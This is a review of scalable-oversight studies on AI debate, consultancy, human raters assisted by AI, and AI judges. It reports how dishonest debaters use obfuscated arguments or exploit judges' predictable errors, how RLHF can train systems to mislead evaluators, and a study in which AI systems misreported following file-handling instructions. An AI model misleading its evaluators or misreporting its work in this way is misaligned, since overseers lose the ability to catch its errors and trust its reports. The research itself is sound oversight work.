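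Michael and colleagues let debates continue for as long as the judge wanted, and hid the story from judges, who had to rely on the debaters. The 19 participants took turns debating and judging. Twelve belonged to New York University's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student trained in Jewish legal argument. Judges received hourly pay regardless of performance, but they competed on a leaderboard. They saw the correct answer after every debate, and the group met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong.

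The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This is a version of the logarithmic score, and the best possible score is 0. A judge who stops at once gets −1 for saying 50%, and for saying 90% gets −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong. The 0.05 penalty for each extra round discourages judges from continuing until the debaters have quoted most of the story. A judge who is 90% confident gains from another round, despite the penalty, if they expect it to leave them about 92% sure of one answer or the other.

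| Procedure | Number judged | Judge accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate between AI systems | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with an AI system | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

When people played the debaters and consultants, the gap between debate and consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time). Their debates were about a third shorter than their consultancies. When the language model GPT-4 played both roles, there was no significant gap.

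GPT-4 was not very persuasive when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, but 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. Irving and Askell had worried that unconvincing dishonest arguments would make judges look better than they are, and this seems to have happened in the AI consultancies.

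Judges' average scores depended heavily on calibration. Judges in the human consultancies were right 74% of the time but averaged −1.24, a worse score than they would have got by answering 50% and stopping immediately. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most 0.2 points of that loss. If they had always assigned 74% to their preferred answer, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty, so they lost points mainly by being too confident when they were wrong. Debate reduced this overconfidence but didn't eliminate it. When judges in human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

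### Persuasive AI debaters

A year later, AI debaters were good enough to help human judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo on questions from the same collection. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second step selected the one most likely to persuade a judge. Software marked which quotations appeared in the story.

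The researchers recruited 30 judges through an annotation company, trained them, and kept 21. They selected the 21 by how much the judges agreed with each other and how well they explained their verdicts, without using the correct answers. This is the kind of filter Irving and Askell had asked for. To find out whether it works, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of the judges who passed with that of the nine who didn't.

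Each judge who passed then received 47 test questions and no further feedback. They were right 88% of the time with debates, 78% with consultancies, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference, which is surprising because questions should help judges resolve what they are most unsure about.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were, this time with an AI judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is encouraging for debate, because AI systems will probably become more persuasive. But the result depends on the verified quotations. The researchers point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

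### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in these experiments had little reason to favour either answer before the debate. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. On many real questions, judges already have a view and may notice mainly the arguments that support it.

Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with judges divided into those who began with mainstream beliefs and those who began as sceptics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate improved the human judges' accuracy in that study, and by more in its own experiment. The later experiment used less familiar topics, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing, on which people had beliefs but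 probably not strong ones.

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through the research platform Prolific and kept 507 responses. In one example, participants first said whether supersonic aircraft had ever existed, then chose between two statements about US policy in the 1970s: that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it had funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. They also rated their confidence, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Each debater wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. Some participants questioned a consultant instead of reading a debate, and others discussed the debate afterwards with other people or with two AI systems.

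The table below gives accuracy before and after the debate or consultancy, but before any discussion. The numbers of people who switched are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to right | Switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
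| Debate, then discussion with AI systems | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

Carro and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the improvement was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). But those judges happened to start well below 50%, so guessing at random after the debate would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 points. Their final accuracy was only 9 points above the consultancy group's, and a difference that size could easily arise by chance in groups this small.

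By this point, the first three groups had all read a debate in the same way, so combining them gives a fairer estimate. Of these 324 people, 48% were right before the debate and 59% after it. 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. This is still good evidence that debate helped, but the improvement is about 10 points, not 16.

Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the debate-only group. Judges' own reports of how much a consultancy helped them might therefore be very misleading.

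Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit of debate transferred to related questions, but accuracy on those questions was not significantly better than chance. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. After the debate about US policy, for example, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the new one afterwards. The test against chance for the new question gave p = 1.0 after correction, and would have given about 0.14 without it.

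People did about equally well on the related question and on the one they had read about, which is the argument for transfer. But the uncertainty around that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so it is compatible with full transfer and with none. Even a clear result would show that people had carried over a belief rather than a skill. Someone who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners existed knows most of what she needs to answer the question about the accident, without becoming any better at judging debates.

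### AI judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges that scored lower than the debaters on standard tests. The first judgements in this table come from models that the researchers had not told to hold any particular belief.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
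| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Most of these models could probably have answered correctly from their training data, so a debate added little information and could lead them to abandon correct answers. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment couldn't have had the answers beforehand, and they were much more accurate with debate (76%) than with consultancy (54%).

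The researchers instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about the general topic, so that some would start out wrong. Among judges given a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers also told the models to change their minds if they saw strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following one instruction and not the other.

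Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debater in ability to gain much, and Gemma too weak to follow the arguments. They call this explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly. Human judges presumably had the largest gap and still benefited, so ability can't be the whole explanation.

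### Did training make the judges better?

The experiments treated their judges very differently, and those with more preparation were more accurate.

| Experiment | Judges | Feedback on their verdicts | Result with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Online workers | After every question | No gain from the arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly experienced debaters | After every debate, plus group sessions | 84% right |
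| Khan and colleagues | 21 chosen from 30 after training | None after initial training | 88% right |
| Carro and colleagues | Online participants | None described | 59% right |

The two studies differed in too many ways to credit training with the difference between 59% and 88%. Khan and colleagues' judges had verified quotations from a story that settled the question, while Carro and colleagues' judges had to choose between two confident accounts of an unfamiliar science. The studies also used different debaters and recruited their judges differently.

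None of these four experiments randomly assigned some judges to receive training and others to go without, so none can show whether training people to judge debates works. The closest thing to evidence is a weak result from Parrish and colleagues, who found that workers' accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points between their first ten questions and their last ten. Accuracy rose by about the same amount when workers saw no arguments, so they were probably getting used to the task rather than learning to weigh arguments.

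Some of the 10-point gap between debate and consultancy may reflect differences in practice. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June. When regular feedback sessions started, participants were experienced at judging human debates but still learning how to handle consultants. The gap remained just significant after the researchers adjusted for who was judging, but this adjustment doesn't account for how much practice each judge had had with each procedure.

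The judges' mistakes suggest what a course might teach. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates that judges got wrong and noted every cause they could find, often several per debate. In 38% of these debates, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater played to a false intuition. In 33%, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's latest reasoning.

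Organisers could prevent early stopping without training anyone, by requiring one more round. This would raise accuracy from 84% to about 89% at most, since some of the judges who stopped early would have been wrong anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement, researchers would need roughly 730 debates in each group, nearly five times as many as Michael and colleagues collected.

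Better judges also can't make up for debaters who miss the best evidence. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts, the honest debater left out important evidence from the story. Khan and colleagues likewise found that weak arguments from the honest debater were the most common cause of error.

The feedback sessions produced plenty of practical advice for judges. To expose a dishonest consultant, a judge could ask for the text around a quotation, or describe how the other answer might be true and ask for evidence against it. With GPT-4, a judge could also ask for a summary of the whole story, because the model sometimes gave away the correct answer in it. Asking for the surrounding text should work on many kinds of liar, but asking for a summary exploits a weakness of one model, and judges who rely on it might do worse against a model that lies better.

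Michael and colleagues recommend giving future judges calibration training and continuous feedback. Judges' confidence already helps predict whether they are right, but the same confidence level can mean different accuracy on different tasks. When Khan and colleagues dropped judgements below 75% confidence, 65% of the judgements remained, and 94% of the remaining ones were right. With the same cut-off, Carro and colleagues found that only 74% were right. An organiser who chose this cut-off based on the first task would trust judges far too much on the second.

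### Arguments too long to refute

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates in 2020 about simple but counterintuitive physics questions, and found that dishonest debaters could avoid refutation by using what Barnes called *obfuscated arguments*. As Michael and colleagues describe it, the dishonest debater makes a long argument with many parts. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can say with confidence which step is wrong.

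Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and nobody knows which. The honest debater can challenge ten steps, but there is a 90% chance that all ten will turn out to be sound. A valid argument would pass the same checks every time. If the judge initially gave the argument a 50% chance of being valid, finding ten sound steps should raise that only to about 53%. Most people would probably become far more confident than that after seeing a debater answer ten challenges in a row.

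This undermines the idea that a lie is easier to refute than to sustain, because the opponent can't show the judge which step is wrong. If the judge accepts an argument because the opponent failed to refute it, the liar wins. If she rejects every long argument she can't fully check, she will also reject honest ones, and debate won't help with the questions that need it most.

Michael and colleagues reply that judges can say they are unsure. A judge who stays near 50% when a debate gets stuck learns nothing from it but isn't misled. This is a clear reason to train judges in calibration, though the judges in their study were overconfident when they felt most certain. They saw little sign of obfuscated arguments in their debates. That is only mildly reassuring, because their debates were about short stories, where a few quoted lines can settle a question about the plot, and the physics debates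 had no such text to quote.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate between a *prover* and an *estimator* that breaks a problem into parts and is meant to mitigate obfuscated arguments. Carro and colleagues list it among the theoretical work on debate. A proof about ideal debaters can't show how well human judges would follow the procedure.

### Predictable mistakes and juries

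A dishonest debater may also win without a complicated argument if it knows what the judge gets wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this *judge hacking*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that judges' systematic errors could make this possible and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

Suppose a judge would be wrong about 10 of the 100 claims a debater could make. If the debater chooses claims at random, the judge will be wrong 10% of the time. If the debater has learned from thousands of earlier debates which claims she gets wrong, it can use one of them in every debate. Training her to recognise nine of the ten would raise her accuracy on randomly chosen claims to 99%, but the debater could still mislead her every time with the tenth.

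A jury can help if its members make different mistakes, because the others can then outvote a judge the debater has fooled. But adding more judges won't help with claims that they all get wrong.

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. For one, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the experiment and counted each person's answer as a vote. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. The later figure is close to the 63% that Condorcet's theorem predicts for three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time.

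When confident judges' votes counted for more, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the study for human judges. This was only two more correct groups out of 72 than ordinary voting produced, and the difference was the same before the debate. Both voting methods gained 14 correct groups from the debate.

People were no more accurate after talking in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes than when they had judged privately. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. An organiser using a jury should probably collect the votes before the jurors talk to one another.

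Among AI judges, the make-up of the jury mattered more than its size. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than three, and requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, whether or not it was right. In panels of seven that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave the judges in these panels different personal characteristics, such as religion and political affiliation, so the result doesn't show which kind of diversity helped.

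These experiments tested how juries handle ordinary mistakes, because the debaters argued for fixed statements and couldn't search for a judge's weak points. A debater trained to exploit human judges would be a much harder test. Choosing how to train jurors would also take more care, since jurors who all took the same course could share blind spots for the debater to exploit.

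## What happens when the AI system being judged also supplies the information?

The judges in the debate experiments knew that one side was arguing for a wrong answer. An evaluator who works with a single AI system usually gets only one answer, which is probably right, and the system may also be her main source of information about the subject.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions with two options each and gets 75 right. An evaluator who knows little about the subject would get 55 right on her own. If she accepted all the system's answers, she would get 75 right, but she would also approve all 25 wrong ones. Her verdicts would be useless for finding errors, and training the system on them would reward every error. She could still be perfectly calibrated if she gave each answer a 75% chance of being right.

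To do better than deferring, she has to reject wrong answers much more often than right ones. If the system is right with probability *a*, and she rejects a share *c* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones, her accuracy is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. This is higher than *a* only if

*c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

When she relies on her own opinion, she rejects 55% of the wrong answers and 45% of the right ones, a ratio of about 1.2. She needs a ratio above 3, and the requirement rises quickly as the system improves.

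| System's accuracy | Ratio needed to beat deference | Right answers she can afford to reject if she catches 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.6% |

This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If approving a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, any ratio above 1 is enough for the 75% system, and even the untrained evaluator's own opinion is useful. An organiser who scores evaluators only on accuracy will therefore encourage them to defer to the system in cases where their disagreement would be useful.

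### Better than guessing, worse than the chatbot

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could be more accurate than a chatbot that was right 75% of the time. The researchers recruited 192 participants online and gave each of them four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The chatbot, based on GPT-3.5, had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was correct on their own, then questioned the chatbot for as long as they liked and gave a new estimate.

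A tutorial told participants that the chatbot was right most of the time but not always. It also taught them ways to question the chatbot, such as asking about specific facts, or clearing its memory and asking again to see whether it contradicted itself. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the chatbot's 75%.

Before the conversation, half the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a very short debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly. The arguments seemed to help when the chatbot was wrong, since participants who had read them were clearly more accurate in those cases, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

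The group without the arguments nevertheless had better Brier scores. Recchia and colleagues explain that these participants trusted the chatbot more and that it was usually right. An organiser who compared only the average scores would have dropped the arguments, even though they helped people notice errors.

In the published figures, participants also did worse than they would have by always accepting the chatbot's answers. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong, or about 38%, and they failed to accept roughly 18% of its right answers. The first rate was about twice the second, but it needed to be three times as high for them to do better than deferring. The 38% also overstates their ability to detect errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot gave the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself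 or worked out the answer from what it told them. It is reasonable to teach evaluators to look for contradictions, but this would fail against a system whose false claims were consistent with one another.

### Research that supports the wrong answer

An evaluator who has just read a plausible answer from a usually reliable AI system is at risk of two related errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

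For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before making a final estimate. Half the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

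The lists didn't help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. For the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the correct answer.

Online research increased participants' average confidence in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, quotes a participant who found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence for an answer, but very little if the searcher wouldn't have recognised one.

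Someone who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in false claims as she learns more. So something went wrong, but confirmation bias may not fully explain it. GPT-4 may have answered the 12 questions wrongly because the easily available evidence points to the wrong answer, in which case that evidence would mislead someone searching online too. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare the participants with people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer.

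The study did include ten people who worked without AI, but the researchers did not assign them at random. This group was also right 73% of the time on average, but its scores varied much more. Two people scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. With ten people this could be chance, but it fits the idea that a shared adviser pulls evaluators towards its own accuracy, which would make weak evaluators more accurate and strong ones less so.

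A popular remedy is to ask evaluators to commit to an opinion before they see the system's answer. This isn't enough by itself, because the participants in both experiments did it and still moved a long way towards wrong answers. Hiding the answer may not be enough either. If a company asks evaluators whether its new model is safe, they can guess what the model would claim and what their employer hopes to hear.

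### Knowing the answer is different from judging it

These results are less encouraging than those of an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a chatbot answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the chatbot alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the chatbot had helped. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and looked for signs of this.

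Recchia and colleagues found the opposite pattern on the general-knowledge questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they didn't consult the chatbot at all. The result held in a replication with a stronger model. The researchers suggest that many participants deferred to the chatbot only when they didn't know the answer.

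An evaluator who answers the questions she knows and defers to the system on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without evaluating any of the system's answers. Suppose she knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and the system gets 75% right whether or not she knows the answer. She answers her 20 correctly and gets 60 of the other 80 right by deferring, for a total of 80. If a later system is right 99% of the time, the same strategy gives her 99.2, only 0.2 more than the system alone. She still can't recognise the system's errors on questions she couldn't already answer.

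The number of messages is only indirect evidence for this account. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, and get more of those wrong, so the pattern doesn't show that cross-examination was useless. The account also doesn't explain the other half of Bowman and colleagues' experiment, which used questions about long stories that participants had no time to read. Participants couldn't have known those answers beforehand, and the length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy. The teams did outperform the system, but on the general-knowledge questions this is weak evidence that people can supervise systems that know more than they do.

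### Showing raters the evidence without the verdict

In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about giving raters an AI fact-checker, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind explains why an increase in overall accuracy can be misleading. An assistant may raise the average by helping raters when it is right, but when it is wrong, it may make them less accurate than they would have been alone. Researchers therefore have to report raters' accuracy separately for the two cases.

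In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared raters with an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which more careful human raters had already labelled. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3%. Letting people decide only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

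The researchers then tried nine ways of helping raters with the doubtful sentences. The only one that significantly improved overall accuracy was showing raters the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had found, without its reasoning or verdict. This raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the fact-checker was right, and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but significantly lowered it when the fact-checker was wrong. With nine comparisons, one modest success (p = 0.023) could be luck. Still, a plausible explanation is that raters who see only the evidence have to judge it themselves because they have no verdict to copy.

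In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. They collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including whether a plan was dangerous and whether an AI system was being deceptive. Without help, the majority vote of three raters was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the AI models. But raters and models made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe could have been right about 78% of the time.

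One group of raters saw three possible answers from a model, each with a short reason. Another group worked through the task in steps, and the model filled in the steps where its confidence was high. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Help given | All items | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | −0.8 | +7.3 | −16.1 |
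| Task split into steps | +2.0 | +11.5 | −14.4 |

Splitting the task into steps made raters better at agreeing with the model but worse at correcting it. The first column shows a slight improvement, but raters' accuracy on the items the model got wrong fell from about 36% to 22%. In one set of questions, the model had filled in 96% of the steps, which left raters little to do except approve its work.

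Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so some of the difference could come from the raters or the conditions. But the losses were large and similar for both kinds of help. Shi and colleagues also tried many automatic rules for choosing between a rater's answer and a model's. On average, the rules did no better than always using whichever source was more accurate overall, so Jain and colleagues' success in dividing the work may be hard to repeat on other tasks.

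### What raters keep when the assistant goes

Assistance and training can produce the same score, but a rater who does well because an assistant finds the right quotation may be no better at finding one herself. Training should make her more accurate on her own, so organisers have to test her without the assistant.

Jain and colleagues tested unassisted raters twice. In the first round, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. In a later round, after more practice, raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time. By then, showing them quotations no longer helped, and showing them the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate.

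This is what we would expect if the raters had become better than their assistant on the hardest sentences. The fact-checker was right on about 60% of those, so skilled raters lost accuracy when they deferred to it over their own better judgement. But the experiment is weaker evidence that practice caused the improvement, because nobody assigned raters to practise or not, and some of the less skilled ones may have left before the later round.

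Organisers can also teach people when to rely on a system, instead of teaching them the subject. Recchia and colleagues mention a 2023 attempt by Mozannar and colleagues to do this with rules written in ordinary language. Jain and colleagues cite research suggesting that human–AI teams do better after training on each member's strengths and weaknesses.

Such a lesson can be useful even if the evaluator's judgement doesn't improve. Suppose the 75% system gets 54 of 60 questions about common diseases right, but only 21 of 40 about rare ones. An evaluator who is right 65% of the time on rare diseases should defer to the system on common diseases and trust herself on rare ones. She would get 54 + 26 = 80 right, instead of the system's 75. She would still miss all six of the system's errors on common diseases.

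The lesson can also go out of date. If a new version gets 34 of the 40 rare-disease questions right, an evaluator who follows the old lesson still scores 80, but would score 88 by deferring to it. Someone has to use questions with known answers to find where each new version fails, and then retrain evaluators.

### Two ways to win approval

So far, the system's mistakes have not depended on who is judging. That changes when engineers train the system on evaluators' approval, because the training can favour the mistakes that evaluators miss.

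Suppose a system is right half the time, and evaluators approve 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. They approve 60% of its answers overall. Training the system could raise that rate to 75% in two ways.

| | Answers that are right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| The system becomes more accurate | 75% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
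| Its wrong answers become more convincing | 50% | 90% | 60% | 75% |

The approval rate is the same in the last two rows, so neither the organiser nor the training procedure can use it to tell them apart. If the system can improve its explanations more easily than its answers, training will tend to produce more convincing errors.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was for some time the standard demonstration of this effect. The researchers trained one model on human approval and another on whether its answers were correct. The second model's accuracy rose, but people's approval of its answers rose only slightly or even fell. In the question-answering task, training did not reward this model for explaining its answers well, so people often marked them "unsure".

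However, there is now good reason to doubt the paper's figures. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They did not correct the others, so those results may still be valid. The original paper reported that people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% in question answering and 18.3% in programming. Those figures are therefore not a reliable guide to how much ordinary training misleads people.

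According to the critique, optimising for human feedback does create an incentive to mislead. The dispute is over whether this paper demonstrated the effect, and the argument in the table doesn't depend on the answer. The size of the effect in current systems is still unknown and probably depends on how easily evaluators can detect the errors that training would otherwise reward.

Evaluators are especially easy to mislead when they see only the system's account of its own work. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) describes AI systems that agreed to open files one at a time and then processed them all in a batch. Nine people who read only the systems' text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which a system had followed the instructions. This was a small test in a single-author preprint, and raters who distrusted every session would have got the same result. Shin also claims to prove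 that nobody can detect the problem from text alone, but the theorem he uses shows only that a reader can't extract more information than the text contains, and the text may contain some information about what the system did. Showing evaluators a log of which files the system opened is still a sensible remedy, because they then don't need training to spot this kind of false report.

### Practising against current systems

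Evaluators might keep up with more convincing AI systems if they trained against the newest ones. Chess players improved by studying programs that could beat them, and evaluators could similarly learn which arguments had fooled them. The best evidence on this comes from a study of persuaders rather than judges.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. Each tried to persuade members of the public on UK policy issues through text conversations. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could earn performance bonuses. They moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a conversation about something else, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate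 experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation. They changed people's views by about 1 point more than before, a difference that could easily be chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

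When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its advantage seems to have come largely from producing more information than a person could in the same time. Such a system would produce claims far faster than an evaluator could check them.

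These results don't show that judges would fail to improve. Resisting an argument may be easier than producing a better one, and the members of the public had no training, no one arguing the other side to help them and no reason to look for errors. Policy questions also often have no agreed answer, so changing someone's mind isn't the same as misleading them. The raters in Jain and colleagues' later round are a more direct comparison, and they apparently improved, but the fact-checker wasn't being trained to fool them.

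The success of the speed limit suggests that organisers should change the procedure as well as train the evaluators. They could limit a system to a few claims at a time and give the evaluator as long as she needs to check each one. However, a true answer sometimes needs a long explanation, so a limit that weakens misleading arguments may weaken honest ones too.

AI systems can also change in response to evaluators who have practised against them. If engineers train a system on those evaluators' verdicts, it will learn from whatever mistakes they still make. To find out whether trained evaluators would still catch more errors after the system adapts, researchers would have to train one group of evaluators and leave another untrained, optimise a separate copy of the system against each group, and compare how many errors each group catches on new questions with known answers. None of these studies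 made that comparison.

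## How are AI judges trained for claims that nobody can check?

AI developers need far more verdicts than even well-trained people can supply, so they increasingly use *AI judges*, language models that grade other systems' answers or choose between them. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) report that each medical answer cost $9.17 to rate when a clinician in Rwanda did it, and about 12 cents with their most expensive AI judge.

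A language model can grade answers without special training, but to improve its grading, developers need some idea of the right verdicts. They don't know what those are for claims that nobody can check, so they can instead train the model to copy experts' verdicts, ask experts to write down what makes an answer good, or train the model on other claims whose answers they know.

### Copying experts' verdicts

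To train a judge to copy experts, developers ask experts to label many answers as right or wrong, then adjust the model until it predicts those labels. They test the judge on labelled answers that they kept out of training. The reward model in RLHF learns in much the same way, but usually from ordinary raters' preferences.

Like the raters in frame-of-reference training, the judge can learn the experts' mistakes along with their knowledge. How much harm this does depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose physicians label 1,000 medical answers and get 100 of them wrong. The mistakes might be random, caused by tiredness or misclicks. Or the physicians might accept every wrong answer that cites irrelevant studies, and make no other mistakes. The table shows what an ideal learner would pick up from each set of labels.

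| The physicians' mistakes | What the judge learns | Agrees with physicians on new answers | Right on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | To recognise correct answers | 90% | 100% |
| Accepting irrelevant citations | To accept irrelevant citations too | 100% | 90% |

A developer who tests both judges against the physicians' labels will choose the wrong one. Collecting more labels from the same physicians won't help, because the new labels will contain the same mistake. The problem gets worse if the developer uses the judge to train another system. The judge rewards that system for citing irrelevant studies, so the system will tend to cite them more often. If wrong answers of this kind rise from 10% to 40% of the system's output, the judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

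The first row of the table describes a more hopeful case, where the judge becomes better than the people who taught it. Burns and colleagues (2023) studied a similar effect called *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor and outperforms it. The strong model may already be capable in the subject, so even unreliable verdicts are enough to show it which of its abilities to use. But if the supervisor's errors are predictable, a strong model can learn to reproduce them very accurately.

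In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model supervises a strong one by criticising its answers instead of labelling them or choosing between them. The criticism only has to suggest a revision that isn't misleading, which is often easier than labelling or choosing. Someone who can't solve a geometry problem may still notice that the answer gives a negative length. However, if the supervisor can't judge the answer, developers may also struggle to tell which of the supervisor's criticisms are misleading.

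### Asking experts for a standard

Experts can also explain their verdicts, and developers can turn the explanations into a *rubric*, a list of criteria for the judge to apply. For HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test for AI models, clinicians wrote separate criteria for each case. If a health worker asks how to treat a sick child, the criteria might require the answer to name the right drug, give the dose, and explain when to send the child to hospital. The AI judge marks each criterion as met or unmet.

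This makes the judge's task much easier, because a clinician has already worked out the correct dose and the judge only has to find it in the answer. But the clinician has to write new criteria for every case. The judge may also miss a dangerous statement that the criteria don't mention.

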